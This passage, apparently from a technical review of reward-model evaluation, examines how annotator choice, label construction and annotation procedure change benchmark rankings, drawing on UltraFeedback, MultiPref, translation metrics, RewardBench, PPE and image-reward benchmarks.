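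The bug can explain only a small part of that change, because the 2,000 examples would affect about 3% of prompts even if each came from a different prompt. Most of the change must come from differences between the two kinds of label, or from errors that Argilla had not yet found. GPT-4 answered different questions in the two steps, and it could compare the responses in only one of them. Ties probably contributed too, because the builder has to pick arbitrarily between responses that share the top score.

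When half the preferred responses change, the share of labels that reverse can be much smaller. Suppose both versions draw the rejected response at random from the other three responses. A label reverses only if the old preferred response is rejected in the new pair and the new preferred response was rejected in the old pair. Each has a one-in-three chance, so only one changed prompt in nine, or between 5% and 6% of all prompts, would have the same two responses with opposite labels. In the other changed prompts, at least one response in the pair is different.

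Researchers kept using both versions. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses the Zephyr pairs, while *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) uses the average of the four aspects. Although UltraFeedback is a training set, researchers also hold back some of its pairs for testing. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, for example, uses 1,000 pairs built from overall scores. A reward model's accuracy on "UltraFeedback" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers used.

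#### Which labels work better for training

Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the aspect averages and another on the overall scores, adding the same older preference data to each training set. They tested both models on four sets of human preferences.

| Test set | Trained on aspect averages | Trained on overall scores |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.2% | 62.0% |
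| OpenAI Summarization | 74.0% | 73.0% |
| Stanford SHP | 73.7% | 73.6% |

The aspect averages had a clear advantage over the overall scores only on WebGPT, the one test set whose data was not used in training. Cui and colleagues suggest that rating aspects separately is more precise, or that GPT-4 applied more consistent standards when it saw all four responses together. Faulty overall scores could also have contributed.

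In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on each kind of label, without a reward model. The chatbot trained on aspect averages scored 61.0 over 11 benchmarks, compared with 60.3 for the one trained on overall scores. The aspect-average version did better on reasoning, truthfulness and instruction-following, and slightly worse on coding and safety. Argilla found little difference between Zephyr and Notus, its own chatbot trained on the rebuilt pairs. Notus scored 91.4% on AlpacaEval to Zephyr's 90.6%, and 7.30 on MT-Bench to Zephyr's 7.34.

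These results slightly favour aspect averages as training labels. Averaging may not be the reason, because the two kinds of label also differed in whether GPT-4 saw the responses together. The results also don't show which labels would be better for testing reward models, since each comparison scored both systems against the same benchmarks.

### Three scorers on the same 500 pairs

*Helpful or Safe?* (ICML 2026) examines what UltraFeedback's preference labels reward. It compares the labels of 500 randomly chosen pairs with the preferences of three scorers. One is Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a general-purpose reward model not trained on UltraFeedback. The other two come from ArmoRM-8B, a reward model that rates several attributes separately and combines them into one score. One is this combined score, and the other is the safety rating alone.

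| Scorer | Agreement with the labels | Matching pairs out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | 73.0% | 365 |
| ArmoRM-8B, combined score | 74.6% | 373 |
| ArmoRM-8B, safety rating | 45.2% | 226 |

*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) lists UltraFeedback's overall score and its four aspects among ArmoRM's outputs. ArmoRM therefore learned to predict them, so its result in the second row is not fully independent evidence about the labels. Skywork's similar result is more informative. The two general-purpose scorers differ by only eight pairs, too few to tell which agrees better with the labels.

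The safety rating agrees with the label on 45.2% of pairs, which is below chance, but safety concerns may explain only a small share of the disagreements. Most ordinary prompts, such as a request for a recipe, produce two safe responses, which gives a safety scorer little basis for rating one above the other. Suppose helpfulness and safety conflict in 10% of pairs, and in those pairs the label always favors the more helpful response while the scorer always favors the safer one. If the scorer picks at random on the other 90%, its overall agreement is 45%. A slight tendency across all pairs to favor the responses that GPT-4 rated lower would produce the same figure. The angle formula also suggests a weak relationship, since 45.2% corresponds to an angle of about 99 degrees and unrelated targets are 90 degrees apart.

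*Helpful or Safe?* scores all three models against UltraFeedback's labels only, and Skywork beats the safety scorer by almost 28 points. The order might reverse if the labels recorded which response is safer, but the paper does not test this. Siththaranjan and colleagues did find a reversal between two reward models when they tested them on helpfulness and on jailbreak prompts.

The paper presents the results as consistent with labels that encode one particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. That is plausible, but results from a single safety scorer are weak evidence for it. The scorer was trained on *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset in which crowdworkers marked question-and-answer pairs as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. More than half of those pairs are unsafe. Cui and colleagues chose UltraFeedback's prompts to cover helpfulness, honesty and similar abilities, so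 the scorer may work poorly on them. A second safety scorer trained on other data, or human safety judgments of the same pairs, would help show whether the results reflect a trade-off between helpfulness and safety or a weak scorer.

The sample of 500 pairs is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the safety result runs from about 41% to just under 50%. A scorer choosing at random would get a result at least this far from 50% about one time in thirty. If conflicting pairs made up 10% of the data, the sample would contain only about 50 of them, too few to compare different kinds of harm. The result may also not hold for the other version of UltraFeedback, in which half the preferred responses are different.

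UltraFeedback rates responses on four aspects, none of which is safety, so changing the weights of the ratings would not reliably make the labels favour safer responses. Combining the ratings into one preference can also hide trade-offs among the four aspects.

### Who should set the weights

An overall verdict can reflect qualities that are not on the list of aspects. An annotator who notices dangerous advice can reject it even if the form has no rating for safety, and can give accuracy more weight in a medical question than in a request for a poem. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that the share of variation in AI judges' overall verdicts that their own aspect scores could explain ranged from 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 74% for GPT-4o-mini. This suggests that aspect ratings often miss part of what decides a verdict. The unexplained part may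 include sensible exceptions, but it also includes bias and inconsistency, so a low share doesn't prove that the overall verdicts are better.

Rating each aspect separately makes it easier to find out why a response won. If an annotator gives only an overall preference for a guide that wrongly says dogs can eat grapes, a developer can't tell whether the annotator missed the error or noticed it and didn't care. A truthfulness rating would show which. Developers can also reweight aspect ratings for a new purpose without paying for more annotation.

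Overall verdicts can leave out how safe a response is. When Ivison and colleagues trained a chatbot on votes from Chatbot Arena, its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with votes from 2023 and to 58.1 with votes from 2024. They infer that the voters generally preferred more toxic answers. The prompts and responses also differed from those in the other datasets they compared, so the voters' preferences may not be the only cause. Separate safety ratings of the same responses would have shown before training whether the preferred ones were less safe.

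Even with separate ratings, someone has to choose the weights, as with images and music. Builders could ask people what they value. In the data that Chen and colleagues analysed, participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 out of 100 on average, factuality at 89, creativity at 70 and agreement with their own values at 54, so equal weights would not match their priorities. However, these stated priorities only partly predicted behaviour. People who said an attribute mattered more to them gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it, but they did not reliably favour responses with more of the text features that Chen and colleagues had chosen to represent it.

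Builders could instead choose the weights that best reproduce annotators' overall verdicts. This avoids relying on what people say they value, but the weights would also reflect what annotators overlook. Weights fitted to the crowdworkers' scores in the study by Hosking and colleagues would give factual errors little importance, so a builder who wanted a benchmark of truthfulness would have to override those weights.

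Another option is to ask for an overall verdict and specify what should matter most. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, tried this with GPT-4.1 as the judge of two models' answers to 500 prompts. One set of instructions, which told it to prioritise accuracy, changed the outcome on an extra 6.7% of prompts beyond the changes seen when rerunning identical instructions. The overall score barely moved because these changes nearly cancelled out. They might not cancel out in a comparison of two reward models if one is much better at detecting factual errors.

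For a question such as whether dogs can eat grapes, annotators could give overall verdicts while someone who can check the facts rates truthfulness separately. To protect against the worst errors, no answer that is both false and dangerous could win. The overall verdicts would then decide between the remaining answers, without fixed weights for the aspects.

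## Expert and crowd annotators judging the same responses

Rating truthfulness properly requires subject knowledge, and experts cost more than crowdworkers. To decide whether to pay for experts, a benchmark builder needs to know how often the two groups would label a pair differently and whether those differences change which model ranks higher. MultiPref, a 2024 preference dataset, is one of the few that can help answer these questions, because both experts and crowdworkers judged every pair.

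### MultiPref and its two groups of annotators

MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs of responses from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair on a five-point scale, from one response being clearly better to the other being clearly better, with a tie in the middle. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the dataset to train reward models, the experts held a graduate degree in a relevant field.

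Researchers who use MultiPref often merge the expert and crowd annotations. *ResponseRank* tests reward models against a majority vote over all the annotations. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds up the votes of both groups, counting a tie as half a vote for each response. Combining the votes hides any difference between experts and crowdworkers.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha kept the groups separate and gave each pair of responses one label from the experts and one from the crowdworkers: A is better, B is better, or a tie. Each group had only two annotators per pair, so there was no majority when they disagreed. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, although MultiPref's builders had assumed that annotators within a group would not vary. The expert label for half the dataset would therefore depend on an arbitrary rule for settling disagreements.

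Jha based the main analysis on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. Experts and crowdworkers gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the pairs, or about 265. In the remaining disagreements, one group declared a tie and the other chose a winner.

Jha found similar rates in human judgments from MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts had judged some of the same answers. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups' labels differed on 30.5%, and they chose opposite winners on 8.5%. Neither group consisted of crowd workers, so a reversal rate of this size can occur without a gap in expertise.

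The MultiPref figures depend heavily on how the analyst labels a group whose votes are split. In the table, "A, then B, then tie" means that a group with one vote for A and one for B gets the label A. The last column compares the ranking of the six language models under expert labels with their ranking under crowd labels.

| Treatment of a split group | Different labels | Opposite winners | Kendall's tau |
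|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pair out | 23.6% | 9.2% | 1.00 |
| Call it a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 1.00 |
| A, then B, then tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 1.00 |
| B, then tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 1.00 |
| A, then tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 0.47 |

Jha calls 9.2% a floor, because people are more likely to be unanimous on easy pairs. But the 2.5% in the next row is the same 265 or so pairs as a share of the whole dataset, not just the unanimous part. The same answers can therefore give a reversal rate anywhere from 2.5% to 29.8%.

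### How much disagreement chance would produce

Jha does not report how often two groups of experts, or two groups of crowdworkers, would disagree, so it is unclear how much of the 9.2% comes from expertise. Two crowdworkers would sometimes disagree with two others, and people also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days and made the same choice in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

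As a rough illustration, suppose experts and crowdworkers choose labels with the same probabilities. On half the pairs, each annotator picks the better response 80% of the time, the worse one 10% of the time, and a tie 10% of the time. On the other half, each annotator picks among the three labels at random. Two annotators then disagree on 50.3% of pairs, and both groups are internally unanimous on 27.3%, close to the 50.1% and 27.6% in MultiPref. In the example, chance alone makes the groups give different labels on 18.3% of the unanimous pairs and opposite winners on 6.9%.

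Other mixtures of easy and hard pairs give somewhat different results, but most of the disagreement Jha found could be the ordinary unreliability of two-person panels. MultiPref's individual annotations could be used to check this directly. If the groups are interchangeable, then among pairs with two votes for each response, both experts should prefer one response and both crowdworkers the other about one time in three. A clearly higher share would be evidence of a real difference between the groups.

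### An identical ranking of six language models

Jha also ranked the six language models by how often their responses won. The expert and crowd labels gave the same order, as they did for the six models in MT-Bench. Many labels can change without affecting such a ranking because some changes help a given model and others hurt it.

Replacing expert labels with crowd labels changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons on average, so by a rough calculation, chance differences between the groups would change its win rate by about one point. The observed spread is larger, which suggests that experts and crowdworkers differ somewhat in which models they favour, even if chance explains most of their disagreement on individual pairs.

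The order might have stayed the same because the choice of annotators hardly matters, or because the models were too far apart for it to matter. From best to worst, the gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha therefore calculated how likely switching annotators would be to change the order of a longer leaderboard.

#### The spacing calculation

Two neighbouring models swap places if the change of annotators moves the lower one up, relative to the higher one, by more than the gap between them. What matters is thus the difference between two shifts. If the shifts are independent, that difference has a standard deviation about $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single shift, which Jha puts at 2.6 points. If the shifts also follow a bell curve, the chance that two models separated by a gap of $g$ points swap is

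$$p = \Phi\left(-\frac{g}{2.6}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping. For a gap of 4.3 points, the chance is 5%.

Next, Jha imagines $K$ models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, about 20 points from best to worst. The gap between neighbours is then $20.1/(K-1)$, so it shrinks as models are added. Treating the $K-1$ neighbouring pairs as independent reproduces Jha's results:

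$$P(\text{at least one swap}) = 1 - (1-p)^{K-1}$$

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given neighbouring pair swaps | Chance of at least one swap | Expected Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 0.9997 | 0.86 |

The last column gives the results of the same method for every pair of models, not only neighbours. With 20 models, at least one swap is almost certain, but most of the order stays the same. Models near the top may well change places, but a model in the top five is unlikely to fall to the bottom five.

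The calculation assumes that models are evenly spaced, but real leaderboards usually have clusters of similar models, which would make swaps more likely. It also assumes that the shifts are independent and follow a bell curve. Independence is doubtful because one model's win is another's loss, and six shifts are too few to show whether they follow a bell curve. Part of the 1.9-point standard deviation also comes from chance, and that part would shrink if each model appeared in more comparisons.

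Jha trusts the larger figures partly because of a separate check. Repeatedly resampling the MultiPref pairs and recomputing both rankings displaced at least one model 28% of the time, the same as the formula's result for six models. This match looks like a coincidence, because the formula gives 28% only for evenly spaced models and about 61% with the actual gaps. The two methods also measure slightly different things, since the resampling reuses the same annotators' answers, whereas the formula treats the shifts as new random draws.

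#### Why the result does not carry over to reward models

These leaderboards rank text generators, and the 1.9-point figure describes the change in their win rates. The gap between two reward models depends only on the response pairs they disagree on, so changing annotators matters most if experts and crowdworkers also tend to disagree on those pairs.

*Diverging Preferences* scored reward models on 500 held-out MultiPref pairs and found that a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model was 65.1% accurate and NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron 63.8%. It counted all the annotators' labels together. Scoring the same models separately against the expert and crowdworker labels, which already exist, would show whether Skywork's 1.3-point lead depends on who did the labelling.

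### Automatic judges compared with each group

Jha came closest to such a test by using language models as judges. Three open models compared the responses in a sample of 2,500 MultiPref pairs, with each pair presented in both orders. Jha then measured how often each judge matched each annotator group's label, counting only the pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

| Judge | Pairs used | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Difference |
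|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1,383 | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1,884 | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 1,904 | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

All three judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts. Jha suggests that developers may have trained these models on preferences collected from crowdworkers, but could not check this. The crowdworkers may also have declared fewer ties, which would lead any judge that usually picks a winner to match them more often. The difference in agreement shrinks to between 2.2 and 4.3 points when Jha includes the pairs on which the judges contradicted themselves.

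Gemma is 0.5 points ahead of the smaller Qwen model against the expert labels and 1.0 point behind it against the crowd labels. This does not establish a ranking reversal, because both margins are smaller than the standard error of each agreement rate (about 1.1 points), and each judge's score comes from a different set of pairs.

How Jha ran the judges mattered more than the choice of annotators. Reversing the order of the responses reversed the verdict on 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the judge. One judge gave the same verdict on only 47.2% of 500 pairs when Jha asked it for a label alone instead of a short structured record.

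#### A judge that agrees with experts instead

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found a much larger difference in the other direction. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 news summaries for qualities such as coherence and relevance. The ratings of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average, depending on the quality, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

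The five crowdworkers agreed with one another quite well, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But their ratings varied with the news article and hardly at all with which of 16 systems had written the summary. Their agreement was therefore of little use for comparing the systems, and a high human agreement rate would have given a benchmark builder false confidence.

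Narayanan tested six sizes of the same model. Average correlation with the experts ranged from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, while correlation with the crowdworkers was between 0.02 and 0.05 for all six. The two rankings have a Kendall's tau of only 0.2, but this isn't good evidence of reversals, because the crowd correlations, unlike the expert ones, are too close together to rank the models.

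The two studies don't establish whether AI judges generally agree more with experts or with crowd annotators, because the tasks differ and the experts in the summary study saw one another's scores before giving their final ratings.

#### Re-ranked translation metrics

Machine translation has an older precedent for reward models in its automatic metrics, programs that score a translation much as a reward model scores a chatbot's answer. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) draws this parallel and argues that both kinds of scorer already often outperform non-expert raters. If so, a reward model would sometimes lose points on a crowd-labelled benchmark for correct judgements.

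*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) compared translation metrics against two sets of human scores for the same competition entries. The competition's original ratings came from crowdworkers for Chinese to English and from a mix of researchers and translators for English to German. The second set came from professional translators who marked every error. Under the professionals' scores, the ranking of metrics "changes completely", and most metrics agreed with the professionals better than the original human ratings did. Because metrics, like reward models, are evaluators, this result is more relevant to reward models than the text-generator leaderboards are. However, the paper ranked metrics by how well they ordered a small number of translation systems, only seven for English to German, so chance may account for some of the changes.

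### Expertise or procedure

The professional translators differed from the original raters in both skills and instructions. Freitag and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps separate the effects of these differences. Crowdworkers and professionals rated the same translations on the same 0–6 scale, and another group of professionals marked errors. Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings of ten sets of translations measures how much changing the raters or the instructions affected the ranking.

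| What changed | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers replaced by professionals, same scale | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Rating scale replaced by error marking, both by professionals | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Expertise mattered more than procedure here. When professionals did the work, a simple rating scale gave almost the same ranking as marking errors, which is much slower. The comparison isn't perfect, because each translated segment received three professional ratings but only one crowd rating, and the crowd's average scores for the Chinese translations were very close together, so some of the low 0.22 is probably noise.

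Expertise also changed the result in a study of literary writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 readers trained in graduate writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers chose between short passages by people and by AI, without knowing which was which. When the AI worked from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers preferred the AI's. Both groups answered the same question in the same format. The trained readers had also written the human passages, though none judged their own, so they may have favoured a style they shared with their peers.

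Expert and general readers no longer favored opposite sides when Chakrabarty and colleagues trained the AI on each imitated author's complete works. Both groups then preferred the AI's passages, general readers by a wider margin. The choice of readers therefore changed the winner for some texts but not others.

#### Experts who discuss their answers

Annotation procedure can make a large difference even among experts. In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for reward models that judge edited images, and tested whether experts should label alone or in pairs. In one condition, four experts each ranked sets of five edited images. In the other, eight experts worked in four pairs, each discussing the images until they agreed on a ranking. Luo and colleagues then measured how often different individuals gave identical rankings, and how often different pairs did.

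| Quality judged | Experts alone | Pairs after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction | 90.3% | 93.3% |
| Leaving the rest of the image unchanged | 82.9% | 95.0% |
| Overall quality | 79.1% | 90.3% |

The largest improvement came in checking for unwanted changes. Luo and colleagues attribute this to small faults, such as a distorted background, that one person easily misses and another can point out. This is plausible, but combining two people's judgments usually makes the result more consistent even if they never speak. A third condition, in which experts labelled separately and the researchers combined their answers, would have isolated the effect of discussion.

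Higher agreement doesn't guarantee more accurate labels, since a confident expert can talk a partner out of a correct judgment. The labels may also have changed less than the table suggests, because experts working alone already matched the majority of all the rankings 95% to 98% of the time, compared with 97% to nearly 100% for the pairs. Luo and colleagues did not test whether the two sets of labels would rank reward models differently.

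In Narayanan's study, the experts who rated the news summaries saw one another's scores before a second round of rating, and their chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers' agreement was 0.49, higher than the experts' in the first round, so anyone comparing only the final ratings would credit expertise with an improvement that came at least partly from the rating procedure.

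#### What annotators disagree about

Whether experts can help depends on why annotators disagree. *Diverging Preferences* manually classified a sample of 50 MultiPref pairs on which annotators had clearly conflicting preferences by the cause of disagreement, and a pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | Share of contested pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | A 356-word or a 53-word answer on whether to give a gold or silver necklace |
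| Formatting | 20% | Headings or a numbered list |
| Unclear request | 20% | Two reasonable readings of the same prompt |
| Taste | 14% | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Errors | 14% | A false statement that some annotators missed |
| Technical level | 10% | A simple or an advanced account of Schrödinger's cat |

Disagreements over refusals made up much of the remainder. With a sample of 50, the 14% for errors is only seven pairs, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the pattern helps explain why MultiPref's experts agreed with each other only half the time. Annotators with a graduate degree in chemistry are better at spotting false claims about chemistry, but they can still disagree about how long an answer about necklaces should be.

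For most of these causes, better instructions would probably help more than better-qualified annotators. A builder could tell annotators to prefer the shorter of two equally informative answers, or to mark a request as ambiguous. The labels would then be more consistent, but partly because annotators would be following the builder's taste instead of their own.

*Diverging Preferences* found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Similarly, a GPT-style judge prompt produced a winner on 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of pairs with high agreement. Benchmark builders therefore can't rely on a reward model's confidence to find the pairs where the choice of annotators matters.

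### Removing inconsistent annotators

Some annotators, whether expert or not, may have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should test for this before they combine people's answers. In one dataset they examined, a person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, and the mean of those scores would look like a mild preference.

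For their main result about labels, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, on a scale from 0 to 100. They report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority label, harmful or harmless, for 18.6% of requests.

The headline figure needs some care because it seems to combine two comparisons. In the detailed analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per request and took a majority vote. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11, which makes 28 changes in total (18.7%). Li and colleagues had also deliberately chosen many borderline requests, where a small shift in ratings is enough to change the majority.

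The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of requests. But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Someone who rates a question about preventing self-harm as harmless and a request for methods as dangerous could count as inconsistent, while someone who rates every mention of self-harm as dangerous would count as consistent. This could also explain why the "consistent" annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing the "inconsistent" annotators might then discard some careful judgments.

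The 18.6% comes from ratings of single requests, so it can't be read as a reversal rate for preferences between responses. The study suggests that screening annotators by qualifications would do little to reduce this kind of inconsistency. Li and colleagues found that people with more education tended to give lower harm ratings, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that they were no more consistent than anyone else.

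## Do published benchmarks rank reward models alike?

Researchers have run many of the same reward models on several public benchmarks, so it is easy to check whether the rankings agree. If they disagree, the annotation protocol may not be the reason, because benchmarks with different protocols also have different prompts and responses, and one may be much harder than the other. If the rankings agree despite these differences, the protocol probably mattered little for those models.

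### Seventeen reward models on five benchmarks

The best evidence of consistency comes from Malik and colleagues, who scored 17 reward models on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE. The ten pairwise correlations between these benchmarks all lie between 0.89 and 0.98. The lowest is between RewardBench 2 and PPE's human votes. The other three that involve the human votes are 0.93 or 0.94, and the remaining six are 0.95 or higher.

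However, Malik and colleagues made three of the 17 reward models bad on purpose by training them on preference data with flipped labels. The worst of them matches only 21.9% of the labels on RewardBench, where guessing would match 50%. That model would rank last on almost any benchmark, and a few extreme cases like it can produce a high correlation regardless of how the benchmarks rank the other models. The table shows the results without those three.

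| Compared with | RewardBench 2, all 17 | RewardBench 2, best 14 | PPE human votes, all 17 | PPE human votes, best 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| PPE correctness | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| PPE human votes | 0.89 | 0.46 | – | – |

The benchmarks identify the same reward models as useless but rank the others much less consistently, especially when one of the two benchmarks being compared uses human votes. Even the 0.46 depends largely on the lowest scorer of the 14 models, and it drops to 0.14 when that model is excluded.

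Sampling error in the scores can't explain much of this. The 14 models span only four points on PPE's human votes, from 59.5% to 63.5%, but with thousands of votes, each score has a standard error of about half a point. The correlations are uncertain because there are only 14 models. The 95% interval around 0.46 runs from about −0.09 to 0.80, and it should be wider because many of the models share a base model or training data.

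#### Two reward models that change places

The same scores contain a fairly clean ranking reversal. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models from the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT, with the same learning rate and one pass over the data. They trained one on the preference data used to build Tulu and the other on the Skywork collection.

| Benchmark | Trained on Tulu preferences | Trained on Skywork preferences |
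|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 78.8 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench 2 | 60.0 | 65.8 |
| RM-Bench | 66.9 | 66.1 |
| PPE correctness | 60.8 | 59.5 |
| PPE human votes | 63.5 | 61.0 |

The Skywork-trained model leads by 8.3 points on RewardBench and trails by 2.5 points on the human votes. A second model with the same Tulu settings scored 78.7 and 63.4 on those two benchmarks, so luck in training is an unlikely explanation. (The second model's PPE correctness score was only 58.8, so the order on that benchmark is not reliable.)

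The Skywork-trained model could lose its advantage on PPE's human votes because of either the labels or the prompts. RewardBench's labels mostly record correctness or suitable caution, while PPE's record what visitors liked. But Malik and colleagues found that Skywork data particularly helps with safety and with staying on topic, and PPE's human votes leave out many of the dangerous requests that RewardBench includes, so the difference in prompts alone could remove the model's advantage.

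The source of the responses can also affect how a benchmark ranks reward models. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. They found that a reward model tends to rank answers from its own base model, or a closely related model, higher than other reward models do. If most of the preferred responses in a benchmark came from Llama models, reward models built on Llama would have a small advantage even if every label were correct.

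### Why good reward models are harder to rank

Frick and colleagues reported a result that seems to contradict the high correlations. They trained language models with nine leading reward models, and the higher a reward model scored on RewardBench, the worse its language model tended to do with human voters. In a similar comparison, Zhou and colleagues reported a positive correlation between RMB scores and downstream results.

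The range of quality among the reward models can explain how a benchmark looks reliable in one study and useless in another. Suppose a reward model's score on any benchmark is the sum of its general quality and a component specific to that benchmark, such as how well its training data suits the prompts and labels. If the specific components are independent and equally variable, the correlation between two benchmarks is

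$$\text{correlation} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of general quality among the reward models and $\sigma_u$ is that of the specific component. Let $\sigma_u$ be 2 points. In a mixed group of good and terrible models, where $\sigma_q$ is 10 points, the correlation is 0.96. Among strong models that differ by only about 1 point in quality, it is 0.20. The benchmarks are the same in both cases.

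If the true correlation were 0.20, a sample of nine models would show a negative correlation about three times in ten. The negative result for RewardBench is therefore weaker evidence against the benchmark than it seems. It suggests that a developer choosing among the top few models would learn little from their order on RewardBench, but it doesn't show that reward models with higher scores are worse.

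Developers may have increased the disagreement between benchmarks by tuning their models to RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark of its kind. Repeatedly adjusting a model until its score rose would have improved the part of the score specific to RewardBench. Malik and colleagues found some sign of this. Scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 were less closely related for other developers' reward models than for the ones they had trained themselves, which they had not tuned to either benchmark.

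The formula also gives a reason not to rely on a high correlation when choosing a benchmark. A developer rarely needs help to reject a reward model that scores 21.9%. It is harder to choose between two models a point or two apart. At that distance, the specific component, which includes the effect of the annotation protocol, is as large as the difference in quality.

### Image benchmarks that disagree

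Benchmarks disagree more clearly on image generation, partly because researchers compare very different kinds of scorer. *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 scorers on two sets of image pairs. GenAI-Bench, from 2024, has about 1,700 comparisons from GenAI Arena, a platform where visitors vote on images. The text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, from late 2025, has 1,000 comparisons. Half of the scorers are general-purpose AI models asked to compare two images, and the other half are specialised reward models. The table shows the accuracy of six of the 16 scorers, in percent.

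| Scorer | Kind | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 74.4 | 73.9 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 70.8 | 65.8 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 67.5 | 64.2 | 74.2 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-8B | Specialised | 69.2 | 73.4 | 84.2 |
| HPSv3 | Specialised | 60.2 | 70.9 | 81.0 |
| HPSv2 | Specialised | 55.0 | 68.8 | 78.1 |

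HPSv2, a small reward model from 2023, beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 3 points on GenAI-Bench but loses to it by almost 16 on Multimodal RewardBench 2. The 3-point lead is only about twice its standard error. However, HPSv3 leads Claude by 5.1 points on GenAI-Bench and trails it by 10.6 on Multimodal RewardBench 2, and chance is unlikely to explain that reversal.

Across all 16 scorers, Kendall's tau between the two rankings is only 0.20, and 47 of the 120 pairs of scorers change order. Of these pairs, 41 consist of a general-purpose model and a specialised one. Within each group the rankings agree quite well, with a tau of 0.68 for the general-purpose models and 0.86 for the specialised ones. The choice of benchmark would therefore appear to matter little in a comparison of specialised reward models alone.

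The main cause may be the images rather than the labels. Multimodal RewardBench 2 appeared more than a year after GenAI-Bench, so its images probably come from better generators. When weak generators produce both images, one is often visibly broken, and a small model trained on people's preferences can learn to notice that. Two polished images may differ only in whether they follow a detail of the prompt, such as putting a cat to the left of a sofa, and a large general-purpose model is probably better at checking that. This is a guess, but it would explain the pattern in the table even if the annotation protocols were the same.

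#### What the verified subset can show

Kan and colleagues noticed that some GenAI-Bench items had mismatched images or wrong labels. They asked three experts to relabel the pairs and kept only those where all three agreed with the original label. HPSv2 still beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 on this subset, by 78.1% to 75.3%. The labels that the experts rejected therefore can't fully explain HPSv2's lead, which suggests that the images and prompts also contribute.

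The subset can't settle the question because it contains no changed labels. It leaves out every pair on which all three experts preferred the image that lost the vote, and those are the pairs on which replacing votes with expert judgments would have made a difference. A better test would keep every pair on which the experts agreed and evaluate all 16 scorers twice, once against the votes and once against the experts' labels. Kan and colleagues must already have both sets of labels.

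#### An older reversal

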